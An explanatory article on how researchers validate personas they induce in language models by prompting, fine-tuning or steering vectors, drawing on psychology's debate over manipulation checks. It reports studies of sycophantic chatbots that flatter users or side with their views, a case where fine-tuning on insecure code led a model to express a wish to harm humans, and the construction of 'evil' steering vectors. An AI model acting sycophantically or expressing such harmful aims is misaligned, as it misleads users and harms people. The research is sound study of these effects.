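# Validating manipulated model personas in AI behaviour experiments

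## What a manipulated persona is and what experiments use it for

A manipulated persona is a character or trait that an experimenter gives a language model to study its effects. The experimenter might make a chatbot warmer, more willing to take risks, or more sycophantic (quicker to side with users whether or not they are right), and then compare it with an unmodified version. A difference in how the two versions behave, or in how the people who talk to them behave, can be attributed to the trait only if the manipulation changed that trait and nothing else that affects the result. This condition is hard to meet because a single sentence of instruction can change the length, tone and accuracy of an answer all at once. Validating a persona means collecting evidence that the condition holds.

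### How a model acquires a trait

A language model is a program that continues text. Its core is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The numerical strengths of these connections are called weights. During pre-training, the first stage of training, developers run enormous amounts of text through the network while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains.

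To predict text well, a model needs some representation of the people in it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) illustrate this in *The Persona Selection Model* with a story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. A pre-trained model continued the story by having David write a lukewarm reference, which requires some representation of his motives. The paper calls such simulated characters personas. In their account, the helpful assistant in a commercial chatbot is also a persona, which later training selects and refines. They are unsure how complete this account is, but it would explain why a model takes on a new character so readily.

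An experimenter can intervene at the model's input, in its weights or in its internal activations. The easiest is the input, where the experimenter can write a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the model receives before the user types anything. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to its Claude models, recommends using the system prompt to set a role, and advises that even one sentence makes a difference to behaviour and tone. Product developers often do this. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,309 system prompts, over 90% of which contained role or identity instructions. System prompts usually cover much more than a role. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of 407 prompts from 62 vendors, also lists tools, output format, refusal behaviour and safety rules.

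Research personas can be very short. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 persona studies and found wordings such as "You are a conservative person", "Speak like Muhammad Ali" and, in a profile laid out like a survey record, "Openness: Extremely High". A prompt does not change the model's weights, so the experimenter can remove the persona by deleting that text.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. To make a model warm, an experimenter would train it on warm replies, after which it would be warm without being instructed to be. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour very different from that shown in the examples. Marks and colleagues describe a case in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and the model then expressed a desire to harm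 humans.

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a network computes on its way from input to output. To find a direction that corresponds to a trait, researchers run the model with and without the trait, record the activations each time, and subtract one average from the other:

*v* = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it)

They then add a multiple of *v* to the activations while the model writes. The direction is called a steering vector, and the multiplier sets the dose, or strength, of the manipulation. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), which compares prompting, steering and fine-tuning across 50 behaviours, used activations from one middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, with 200 examples for each behaviour. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues built vectors for occupations, such as mergers lawyer, and subtracted the activations for the same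 question under the model's default prompt to cancel out the question's content. Adding these vectors raised the share of answers that were coherent and fully in role by up to 22.8 percentage points on one model but by no more than 7.0 on another, so a vector named after a trait may have little effect on it.

### What experimenters do with personas

Some experiments test how a trait changes the model's own behaviour. In *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025), the researchers built steering vectors for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They turned each trait up or down in a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model and had it play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better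 if both cooperate than if both defect. Each opponent either always cooperated, always defected or chose at random. The researchers measured the model's own forgiveness, retaliation, troublemaking and exploitability. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) cites a similar experiment by Sakai and colleagues, who found that inducing agreeableness could lead to cooperation in all three GPT models they tested.

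Agreeableness does not always produce compliance. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, describes simulated Milgram experiments, in which an authority figure orders the participant to give another person electric shocks. Models prompted to be highly agreeable disobeyed much earlier than models with no personality prompt. An agreeable person could plausibly defer to the experimenter or take pity on the victim, so interpreting the result requires knowing which tendency the prompt strengthened.

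Other experiments measure effects on the people who talk to the model. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each from a pool of thirty, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided alone, after chatting with an ordinary AI chatbot, or after chatting with a more sycophantic one. The two chatbots differed only in their system prompts, and the sycophantic one's prompt encouraged it to help participants feel confident in their leaning. The ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. The sycophantic one weakened that convergence but did not drive people further apart than they would have been without a chat.

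Conlon and Schwardmann also checked that the prompt had worked. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when it favoured the participant's leaning, while the sycophantic chatbot was 59 points more likely. The same prompt made the chatbot more agreeable and more flattering in all thirty tasks. How to interpret this depends on the definition of the trait. Conlon and Schwardmann count agreement and flattery as secondary measures of sycophancy, so they treat the increase as further confirmation. A researcher who wanted to isolate the effect of one-sided arguments would have to treat the flattery as a rival explanation.

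Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, took more care to keep style constant. Their sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots had the same instructions on tone, formatting and conversational style, and differed only in how they were told to respond to a user's views. In a three-week study of 1,364 people, those with the sycophantic chatbot reported slightly lower satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

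A model can also take the place of the human participant. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) used a foraging game that 764 people had already played. Players choose among nine numbered locations, and higher-numbered locations offer more reward but also more danger from a predator. Without personas, risk preferences varied about half as much among simulated players as among people, so the researchers wrote personas to create the missing variety. Playing alone, "averse" personas chose location 3.11 on average, "neutral" ones 4.45 and "risky" ones 7.18. Human players averaged 4.94.

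Okada and colleagues then put the simulated players in pairs. Partners moved towards each other's choices, as people did, but the researchers detected none of the responses to each other's moves that people showed. Language models may compromise differently from humans, or the persona prompts may have made the players rigid. Okada and colleagues themselves say that personas may have led to more deterministic behaviour. The solo scores confirm that the prompts changed risk-taking, but they cannot show whether the prompts also made players less responsive to a partner.

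Personas can bring simulated results closer to human ones. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), simulated respondents with personas matched human respondents on all three psychological effects studied. Without personas, the model produced one effect that the human sample did not show: reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of an offer because an opponent made it. Researchers running such simulations also need to specify whom the persona represents, and many don't. Batzner and colleagues found that 43% of the studies in their review aimed at an undifferentiated general population, and that only 35% discussed how representative their personas were.

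### From the assigned condition to the outcome

These experiments all have the same causal structure. The experimenter assigns a condition, such as a warm or neutral system prompt. The condition changes the target trait, which is the one attribute the experimenter intends to change. It may also cause off-target changes, which are shifts in other traits, style, competence or unrelated choices. The target trait and the off-target changes can each affect the outcome.

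```
assigned condition  →  target trait        →  outcome
assigned condition  →  off-target changes  →  outcome
```

A little arithmetic brings out the difficulty. Suppose that effects simply add up, that there is only one off-target change, and that:

- the condition raises the target trait by *t* points, and each point moves the outcome by *b*;
- the condition raises the off-target attribute by *s* points, and each of those moves the outcome by *c*.

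The difference in outcome between the two conditions is then *bt* + *cs*. The researcher wants to know *b*, but the experiment measures only the sum. If *t* is zero, the trait did not change and the whole difference comes from something else. The two terms can also have opposite signs and cancel, so finding no difference does not prove the trait has no effect.

A manipulation check estimates *t* to test whether the manipulation changed the target trait. A discriminant check tests whether the manipulation left other constructs unchanged, in which case *s* should be close to zero. Conlon and Schwardmann's count of one-sided arguments is a manipulation check. Testing whether their sycophantic prompt also made the chatbot worse at arithmetic would be a discriminant check.

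Both quantities are harder to measure than they look in the algebra, because a trait such as warmth is a construct, an attribute that researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from several kinds of behaviour. Friendly wording is one sign of warmth and patience with a rude user might be another, but a prompt could produce the wording without the patience. The construct validity of a manipulation is the degree to which it changes the construct it is named after, and only that construct.

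A confound is anything other than the target trait that differs between the conditions and affects the outcome. (Some statisticians use the word only for causes that precede the treatment, but experimental psychologists use it more broadly.) An off-target change is harmless if it doesn't affect the outcome. If it does, random assignment can't remove the confound, because the manipulation itself causes the change. Other confounds come from careless design. Lin describes a study in which researchers addressed simulated Chinese participants in Chinese and simulated American participants in English, so any difference could have come from either the language or the culture.

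### A running example and three claims

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher asks one model the same 1,000 factual questions under two system prompts. The neutral prompt is "You are a helpful assistant", and the warm prompt is "You are a warm, caring assistant who wants the user to feel supported". Some of the questions include a mistaken belief held by the user. The model gets 10% of the questions wrong under the neutral prompt and 16% under the warm prompt. The researcher is inclined to conclude that warmth makes models less accurate. Others have studied this question with real models.

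The answers also became shorter, falling from an average of 180 words to 120, and the model more often agreed with users' mistaken beliefs. Shorter answers leave less room for working through a problem, and agreeing with a false statement is an error whatever the tone. If the effects add up, the shortening might account for two of the six extra percentage points and the agreeableness for three, which would leave one for warmth. Warmth might also account for all six. We can't tell which is right from the two error rates alone.

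The researcher could make three claims from this experiment. The most modest is that the prompt had an effect. To support it, the researcher needs to ask the same questions with the same settings under both prompts, and collect enough answers to rule out chance. The claim would still hold even if the warm prompt had not made the answers any warmer. It is enough for a company that only has to choose between these two prompts.

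Expressed warmth is the warmth a reader can see in the answers. To claim that it caused the extra errors, a researcher must show that readers find the answers warmer, and must separate the warmth from the answers' brevity and agreeableness. For example, the researcher could find a prompt that produces equally warm answers of the original length that do not give in to users' mistakes.

The most ambitious claim is that warmth as a disposition has this effect. A disposition is a stable tendency, so it should appear across many situations and wordings, and in what the model does as well as how it phrases things. One prompt and one set of questions cannot establish that. A researcher would also need to find the same rise in errors after fine-tuning or steering for warmth, and on quite different tasks. The effect may not carry over to other tasks. *Consistent but Biased* (2026), an experiment on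 personas in simulated clinical decisions, cites earlier work in which the story around a task explained several times more of the variation in models' behaviour than the assigned persona did. Lin's more basic worry is that a prompt that opens "Everyone agrees with X" and then asks for the model's opinion may make words of agreement more probable without engaging anything like the human wish to belong. Similarly, a warm prompt may only elicit warm vocabulary. Under Lin's rule for psychological claims about language models, which also applies to these three claims, a stronger claim must meet all the evidential requirements of the weaker ones as well as its own.

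## What psychology asks of an experimental manipulation

Experimental psychologists have had to defend claims like these for decades, because they cannot produce anxiety or anger in a person directly. In experiments published in 1959, Stanley Schachter tested whether anxious people seek company. An experimenter told participants that they would receive a series of electric shocks. The participants rated their own anxiety and then said whether they wanted to wait alone or with others. *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* (Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez, 2018) reports that the threat raised anxiety in the first experiment but not significantly in the follow-ups. The threat might also have made participants resent the experimenter, which may itself make people want company.

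### Valid scores and valid manipulations

Psychologists first developed the idea of construct validity for tests. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that when no single observation defines the quality a test measures, researchers must judge the test by whether its scores behave as a theory of that quality predicts. A conscientiousness score, for example, should predict achievement at work. The web of predicted relationships around a construct is called its nomological network. Lin also describes a stricter, causal account of validity, in which a score is valid only if the attribute exists in whoever takes the test and changes in it cause changes in the score.

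A manipulation acts on the attribute from the other side, and a manipulation check depends on both links:

```
valid score:          attribute     →  score
valid manipulation:   manipulation  →  attribute
manipulation check:   manipulation  →  attribute  →  score
```

If the score doesn't change, either link may have failed. If it does, the manipulation may have changed it in some other way. Hauser and colleagues give the example of a participant who isn't scared by a film but rates herself as scared because she can tell it was supposed to be frightening.

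Construct validity is also separate from internal validity, which concerns whether the manipulation caused the observed difference. In the running example, the claim that the prompt had an effect needs only internal validity. Calling the cause "warmth" requires construct validity as well, and the researcher cannot establish that by adding more questions.

### Campbell and Fiske's criteria

Psychologists still test measures with a procedure that Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959. The researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and correlates every score with every other. Different measures of one trait should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree more than measures of different traits do (discriminant validity).

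Using more than one method matters because scores from the same method tend to correlate whatever they measure. Someone who ticks "agree" beside every statement will score high on any trait for which agreeing with each item raises the score. Language models do this too, and Lin cites a study in which models endorsed both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert".

Suppose a researcher writes 200 different system prompts and scores the model under each one for warmth and for deference, meaning how readily it gives way to the user. She uses a questionnaire that the model fills out about itself, and human raters who read its conversations. These invented correlations show what she might find:

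| | Warmth (questionnaire) | Deference (questionnaire) | Warmth (raters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference (questionnaire) | 0.70 | | |
| Warmth (raters) | 0.45 | 0.20 | |
| Deference (raters) | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The two warmth measures correlate at 0.45, so they have something in common. By Campbell and Fiske's criteria, this correlation should be higher than those between different traits measured by different methods, and it is (0.15 and 0.20). It should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. This is true for the raters (0.35) but not for the questionnaire (0.70). The questionnaire's warmth and deference scores mostly reflect something they share, perhaps a tendency to say yes. With three or more traits, the pattern of correlations among the traits should also be similar across methods.

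Weak agreement can also come from noisy measures. A score's reliability is the share of its variation that isn't random error, and its correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of that share. In Lin's example, a personality inventory with a reliability of 0.40 could correlate at most √0.40, or about 0.63, with even a perfectly measured criterion.

The same reasoning applies to manipulations, with changes in place of correlations. A prompt meant to make a model warmer should raise scores on every reasonable measure of warmth and change scores on measures of deference or competence much less. Some change in related constructs is legitimate if the theory predicts it. For instance, putting people in a good mood should also make them more creative and more prone to false memories, so those changes would be evidence that the mood manipulation worked.

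### How often psychologists meet the standard

*Construct Validation of Experimental Manipulations in Social Psychology* (Chester and Lasko, 2021) examined 348 manipulations from the 2017 issues of the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, one of the field's leading journals. Experimenters had created the vast majority of them for the study at hand, without validating them beforehand. Only a minority had a pilot test or a manipulation check. About a third had a check, according to *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* (2024), and many of the checks were a single question about how the participant felt.

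Roughly 42% of the manipulations had no validity evidence, VCU News reported in *An untested foundation?*. They relied on face validity, meaning that they looked as though they ought to work. *New Content From Perspectives on Psychological Science*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that 9% had both a citation for their validation and a pilot test or check. Chester doesn't conclude that the other experiments were wrong, only that "their validity is just unknown", as he told VCU News.

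Chester and Lasko recommend that experimenters validate a manipulation before using it to test a hypothesis, and that they use validated manipulation checks. They also recommend standard protocols, so that evidence about a manipulation can accumulate across studies. They want experimenters to estimate the size and duration of a manipulation's effect, and to measure its effects on several constructs in the nomological network, not just the target construct.

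This last recommendation is the one that psychologists follow least. Fiedler, McCaughey and Prager (2021), in *Quo Vadis, Methodology?*, graded the checks in 175 studies that one section of the same journal published in 2018. About 40% of the studies had a check of some kind:

| Type of check | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Gave away the purpose of the study or the desired answer | 10% |
| Tested only whether participants had noticed or remembered the instructions | 5% |
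| Tested for the intended change but not for others | 19% |
| Tested for the intended change and tried to rule out others | 5% |

Only the studies in the last row attempted what Campbell and Fiske's logic requires. Reviews of published articles miss unreported pilot tests, so the true figures may be somewhat better.

### The dispute over manipulation checks

Fiedler and colleagues come close to saying that psychologists should simply run more checks. An experimental hypothesis has the form Δ*x* → Δ*y*, meaning that a change in *x* produces a change in *y*. It predicts nothing about *y* unless the treatment has changed *x*, so they regard a check on *x* as a logical precondition of the test. They also think a check matters for replication. If a second laboratory repeats an experiment and finds no effect, the hypothesis may be false, or the treatment may have failed to change *x* this time,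 and only a check can distinguish the two.

Fayant, Sigall and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitations of Manipulation Checks*, reply that a passed check cannot establish that the intended variable caused the result. They build on an argument that Harold Sigall and Judson Mills made in 1998. A passed check adds nothing if nobody can think of another explanation for the result, and it doesn't rule out another explanation if there is one, because the manipulation may have changed other variables along with the intended one. In one of their examples, a speaker declares a strong commitment to student activities, which is meant to make her likeable, and students then find her message more persuasive. A likeability rating confirms that they like her more, but her declaration may also have raised her perceived status or improved the students' mood, and either could have made her more persuasive.

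Fiedler and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to describe how evidence should shift belief between two hypotheses, and their formula shows where the sides really differ:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose we think likeability and status are equally likely to have made the speaker persuasive. The declaration would probably raise her likeability rating in either case, say with a probability of 0.9, so the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1 and the odds stay even. Now suppose we also measure her perceived status and find it unchanged. That result might have a probability of 0.8 if likeability was responsible and 0.1 if status was. The ratio is then 8, and the odds become eight to one in favour of likeability.

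Fayant and colleagues are therefore right about the ordinary check, which measures only the target trait, but their argument is much weaker against checks that also measure the rivals. Fiedler and colleagues admit that nobody can measure every possible side effect, and they ask experimenters to rule out only the rival explanations that theory makes plausible.

Fayant and colleagues also argue that a failed check is no evidence for a rival explanation, since the measure may be at fault. This is fair for an untested one-item rating but less persuasive for a measure that has detected similar changes many times. If such a measure shows no change in the target trait, the trait probably didn't change, and any difference in the outcome needs another explanation.

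They also worry that a passed check gives researchers too much confidence. They asked 101 social psychologists at a 2016 conference to evaluate an abstract of the likeable-speaker experiment, and half read a version that reported a successful check. Those readers were slightly more certain that likeability had caused the effect (5.12 against 4.53 on a ten-point scale), but a gap that size could easily be chance. Of the readers whose version had no check, 71% said that adding a successful one would allow the causal conclusion, whereas only 40% of those shown a successful check said that it did.

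Hauser and colleagues raise a different objection, that a check can change the participant and so erase an effect or produce one. They cite an experiment in which sad material lowered people's satisfaction with their lives, but not if the experimenters first asked them to describe their feelings. Describing the feelings apparently led people to attribute them to the material and discount them. In other experiments, people's judgements depended on how easily they could recall examples, but only if they had first rated how easy the recall was.

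A well-known replication shows how hard this is to sort out afterwards. In a 1988 study, people who held a pen between their teeth, which forces a smile, found cartoons funnier. The replication, run across many laboratories, did not find this effect. The researchers had added a video camera to check that participants followed the instructions, and had told them about it. In a later experiment, the effect appeared without the camera and disappeared with it, but the difference between the two results was not statistically significant. Psychologists still disagree about whether the camera explains the failed replication.

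Moving the check to the end of the experiment avoids contaminating the outcome but creates other problems. An angry participant may no longer be angry after punishing the person who insulted him. Another may infer from the punishment she chose that she must have been angry. Hauser and colleagues found that experimenters rarely address any of these problems. Of 204 articles with manipulation checks from five psychology journals, 180 used a verbal check and never varied its position.

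Hauser and colleagues say they don't want to abandon manipulation checks. They suggest running the experiment with and without the check, which means four conditions instead of two, or using a measure that participants won't notice, such as facial expressions scored by observers who don't know the condition. They prefer a pilot study, in which a separate group of similar people receives the manipulation and the check but not the main task. Fiedler and colleagues also accept pilots and agree that blatant self-reports do harm, so the disagreement on this point is mostly about emphasis.

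Using manipulation check scores in the main analysis gives only correlational evidence. When Schachter's threat failed to raise anxiety overall, he regrouped participants by how anxious they said they were, and the anxious ones did prefer company. But he had not randomly assigned people to be anxious, so the result doesn't show that anxiety caused the preference. Mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through a measured variable, has the same weakness when that variable is a manipulation check.

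Han and Lee (2024), in *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?*, simulated such analyses and found that the estimates became unstable when the manipulation worked well and the check measured it accurately. The check score then almost duplicates the condition, so the analysis can't separate their contributions. If the two correlate at 0.95, the standard error of each estimated effect is about 3.2 times (1/√(1 − 0.95²)) what it would be if they were uncorrelated.

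Gruijters (2022), in *Making inferential leaps*, takes the most sceptical position, arguing that passing a manipulation check does not improve causal inference and probably weakens it. Gruijters wants researchers to assess how specific a manipulation is, make predictions that could easily fail, try to cast doubt on alternative explanations, and compare the explanations that remain. Most of this is compatible with what Fiedler and colleagues want from a good check, since assessing specificity means measuring what else the manipulation changed. Fayant and colleagues recommend using several different manipulations of the same construct, each with its own irrelevant features. If a smile, a favour and a shared hobby all make a speaker more persuasive, likeability is a better explanation than anything peculiar to one of them.

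### Which standards carry over to language models

Much of the case against checks depends on participants remembering that someone asked them a question. A language model starts each new conversation with no memory of the last, unless the product stores one. A researcher can therefore ask the warm model the outcome questions in one set of conversations and the check questions in another, with the same system prompt in both. She can also copy a conversation at its tenth turn and continue it twice, once with the check questions and once with the outcome questions, which is impossible with a human participant.

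The manipulation check and the measure of behaviour have to be run in separate conversations. If they share one, the model's answer to the check becomes part of the text it continues, and Lin points out that this pushes later answers towards consistency with earlier ones. A model that has just described itself as caring may then write more caringly.

When the participants are people, a manipulation check can still affect their behaviour. For example, asking users midway through a study whether their chatbot seems sycophantic could change how they treat its advice. Conlon and Schwardmann avoided this by checking what the chatbot had written, the kind of unobtrusive measure that Hauser and colleagues recommend.

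Pilot tests carry over well to experiments on models and take little effort, but their results go out of date. Hauser and colleagues advise piloting shortly before the main study, because the meaning of films and words can change over the years. A company can update a hosted model from one week to the next, and Lin treats evidence of reliability as applying to one version only. Because pilots are so easy to run, researchers may also be tempted to try fifty warm prompts and report the one that gave the most striking result. Choosing the prompt by its manipulation-check scores alone, before looking at the outcome, removes most of that temptation.

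Lin also warns against treating a thousand answers from one model as though they came from a thousand people. The answers all come from the same weights, so the usual formulas make the result look more certain than it is. Following the advice to use several manipulations helps here. Suppose five wordings of the warm prompt raise the error rate by 6, 1, 5, 0 and 3 percentage points. A researcher who asked 10,000 questions under only the first wording would estimate the 6 very precisely, but would not learn that the average across the five wordings is 3.

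Blinding is hard to apply to models. Psychologists try to keep participants from working out what a study is about, but a model has to process the manipulation as text and may infer a whole situation from it. Lin describes a pricing experiment by George Gui and Olivier Toubia in which a product's price rose from $5 to $8. The model seemed to respond as if competitors' prices and past prices had risen too, so simulated shoppers became more likely to buy as the price went up, before demand eventually fell. Telling the model explicitly what the experiment was varying restored a plausible demand curve, but at the risk of changing the simulated decision. Persona prompts could have the same problem. For example, "You are a warm, caring assistant" may suggest a user in distress, for whom a short, soothing answer would be suitable.

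Self-reports are weaker evidence from a prompted model than from a person. If the system prompt tells a model to be warm and the researcher then asks how warm it is, the model can answer "very" just by reading the instruction. The paper on reminders of control raises a similar concern about people. Experimenters often ask participants to recall an occasion when they lacked control, and then to rate how much control they had. A low rating may show only that they recalled the right kind of event, not that they feel powerless now. In Fiedler and colleagues' scheme, a prompted model's self-report is little better than an attention check showing that the instruction was received. Even without such an instruction, models' self-reports often fail to match their behaviour.

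Some unobtrusive measures lose their value for the same reason. Hauser and colleagues suggest counting emotional words in participants' essays, since people seldom realise that anyone will count them. But for a model told to be warm, using warm words is the most direct way to follow the instruction. Counting them is a reasonable check on expressed warmth, but a claim about a disposition needs evidence from behaviour that the prompt did not ask for. Lin argues that the more precisely a prompt specifies the response, the more the test measures instruction-following. But a vague prompt leaves the model free to respond to something the researcher never intended, so no wording avoids both risks.

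A manipulation can produce the right behaviour without engaging the mechanism it is named after, which Lin calls a manipulation-validity failure. Lin's example is the prompt "Everyone agrees with X" from the previous section, which could satisfy every requirement of a controlled experiment and still not manipulate social pressure. Lin's framework is called dual because it requires evidence both that the scores mean what the researcher says they mean and that the design supports the causal claim.

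This matters most to a researcher who uses a model to study human conformity, because predictions about people depend on why people conform. Lin proposes defining a computational analog, which would keep the construct's explanatory role without requiring the model to have human feelings or assuming a human mechanism.

One way to test for such a role is to change the circumstances that ought to matter. Lin describes how Llama 2 70B, a Meta model, beat humans and GPT-4 at recognising social blunders when the right answer was that the speaker hadn't known something. The researchers then wrote versions in which the speaker probably had known. The model still answered that the speaker hadn't, so its high score had come from a habit of giving that answer. A comparable test for conformity would vary whether the group will see the answer. People who conform to be accepted should do so less in private,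 whereas a model that merely associates "everyone agrees" with agreement should answer the same way in both conditions.

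## Defining the trait and choosing how to induce it

Before prompting a model to be warm, a researcher has to decide what counts as warmth. The literature on language models offers little help, because researchers use "persona", "trait", "role" and "character" interchangeably, as Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues observe in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026). As a working solution, they define each trait by a short description and a scoring rubric. A language model, called a trait judge, then uses the rubric to score how strongly a text shows the trait.

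Everything in a persona description becomes part of the manipulation, including things the researcher never meant to vary. Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe their impolite character as someone who "says exactly what he thinks" and their polite character as "warm, patient, and genuinely attentive", so the two differ in candour and warmth as well as politeness. They describe their sycophantic character's words as "a warm, empty echo" of other people's thoughts. A researcher who used this description to compare sycophancy with warmth would confound the two.

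### Writing the definition

A good definition lists the trait's facets, which are the narrower tendencies that make it up. It also names the neighbouring traits that a reader might confuse with it, and the behaviour that would count against it. For the warm assistant in the running example, it might look like this:

| Part of the definition | Entry for warmth |
|---|---|
| Facets | Friendly wording; acknowledging how the user feels; patience with a confused or rude user |
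| Neighbouring traits | Deference; flattery; groundless reassurance; chattiness |
| Evidence against | A friendly opening followed by a brush-off; irritation when the user asks the same thing a third time |

The facets of warmth exclude agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, because including it would make warmth lower accuracy by definition. The experiment could not then test whether warmth has that effect.

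Personality questionnaires have long included items that count against a trait. In the Big Five inventory used in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025), "I make people feel at ease" counts towards agreeableness and "I insult people" counts against it. Frising and Balcells also point out that such traits are sums of quite different items. Two people can have the same extraversion score for different reasons, and a model told to "be extroverted" could comply in many ways.

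Some traits are especially similar to warmth. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) lists 53 traits, 17 of them for models that talk to patients. Those 17 include empathy, excessive validation, premature reassurance and over-intimacy. A patient might call any of these warm, but a clinician would want only empathy.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues show that one trait label can cover several distinct behaviours. They divided "evil" into four facets taken from the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm as a means to an end, attacks on people who threaten one's self-image, harm justified by ideals, and sadism. They divided sycophancy into validating the user's emotions, avoiding direct criticism of a problematic view, and accepting the user's premise. They then had a language model label the facets in the texts from which they had computed their steering vectors. Emotional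 validation was rare in the sycophantic texts, so an experimenter who used that vector to study the effects of emotional comfort would mostly be studying other behaviour.

They also induced evil in three kinds of text: a description of an evil character, a dialogue and a story. The cosine similarity between each pair of resulting vectors was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Each vector still raised the judge's evil score by an average of 10 to 13 points out of 100. In OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the description vector produced more attacks prompted by threats to self-image, while the dialogue vector produced more idealism and very little sadism. In a second model, Apertus 8B, the dialogue vector produced more sadism.

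All three vectors would pass a check that tested only whether the output was evil. If they then had different effects on some outcome, "evil" would be too coarse a name for the cause. The reversal between models also shows that the same format can bring out different facets in different models, so a researcher has to label the facets for each model.

### Prompting and the connotations of words

Prompts usually induce a trait with a list of adjectives, a prose description, or a few example answers for the model to imitate. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) took three templates from earlier research and filled each with three sets of adjectives. One of the resulting prompts was "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate." Another replaced the last two adjectives with "cooperative" and "empathetic".

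These substitutions can matter a great deal for some outcomes. If the outcome is behaviour in a Prisoner's Dilemma, including "cooperative" in the prompt amounts to an instruction to cooperate, so a rise in cooperation would be poor evidence that agreeableness had caused it. A simple precaution is to remove from the prompt any word that names the outcome.

The connotations of a prompt's wording are harder to spot. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, reviewed 47 papers and identified nine common formats for giving a model a demographic identity. They then asked models, in English, to describe themselves. When the prompt assigned the identity directly and named it explicitly, as in "You are a Hispanic woman", the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 wrote 72.2% of its Hispanic self-descriptions in a language other than English. When the prompt implied the identity with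 a title and surname, as in "Ms. Hernandez", the model wrote all of them in English. Presenting the identity as answers in an interview also removed the effect in that model.

Lutz and colleagues studied demographic groups, but trait words have associations too. Telling a model to be "caring" may make it write like a nurse or a greetings card, which would change more than its warmth. Using example answers avoids relying on a single adjective, but the model may copy their length, vocabulary and subject matter along with the trait.

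### Fine-tuning and the habits of the rewriter

To fine-tune a model for warmth, a researcher typically starts with ordinary conversations and has another language model rewrite the assistant's replies to be warmer. Training then adjusts the weights to make each word of the rewritten reply more probable given the words before it. Many researchers use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of replies instead of single ones, and trains the model to favour one reply in each pair.

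The model learns from every consistent feature of the rewritten replies. If the rewriter tends to cut caveats, add exclamation marks or soften corrections, the fine-tuned model will probably do so too. Softened corrections would be a serious problem in the running example, because the training data would directly teach the model to tolerate users' mistakes.

Training text can shape a model's personality even when nobody wrote it for that purpose. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) continued the pre-training of models on text from different fields and measured their personalities. The scientific and mathematical text had the highest proportion of commands, nearly double that of the other fields, and the model trained on it was agreeable but unimaginative, a "Polite Lecturer". The comparison can't establish that the commands were responsible, because it covers only a few bodies of text that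 differ in many ways. It is still a reason to measure sentence types, length and vocabulary in a training set before using it.

A researcher can reduce the problem by having the same rewriter produce a neutral version of every reply and training a second model on the neutral versions. Habits the rewriter shows in both versions then affect both models.

### Steering and what the contrast examples share

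Moskvoretskii and colleagues computed their vectors with a widely used method. They wrote five pairs of opposite descriptions for each trait and combined them with 20 questions, which gave 100 texts on each side. After the trait judge scored every text, they discarded those that were incoherent or failed to show the intended side of the contrast. For each remaining text, they averaged the activations at one layer over all the tokens (words and word fragments) that the model generated. Subtracting the trait-negative mean from the trait-positive mean gives the vector *v*. Steering replaces each activation *h* at the chosen layer with *h* + α*v*, where α is the dose. A negative α pushes the model away from the trait.

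Subtraction removes whatever the two groups have in common, such as the topics of the questions, but keeps every average difference between them. Suppose the trait-positive texts average 8 for warmth and 6 for brevity on some internal scale, and the trait-negative texts average 2 for both. If *w* and *b* are the directions for warmth and brevity, the difference is *v* = 6*w* + 4*b*. Adding half of *v* to the activations raises warmth by 3 units and brevity by 2. More examples would only give a more precise estimate of the same mixture. Researchers can fix this by matching the two groups for length, format and readiness to agree before subtracting.

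The groups can also have different authors. In *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*, Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025) took trait-positive answers from an existing dataset and had GPT-4.1 Mini write trait-negative counterparts. Any pattern found only in GPT-4.1 Mini's answers could therefore have entered the vectors with its sign reversed.

The judge could also introduce contamination, since it decides which texts to keep, but the choice of judge seems to matter little here. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 Mini with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the judge, the old and new vectors for each trait had cosine similarities of at least 0.93. Changing the kind of text had altered the direction far more.

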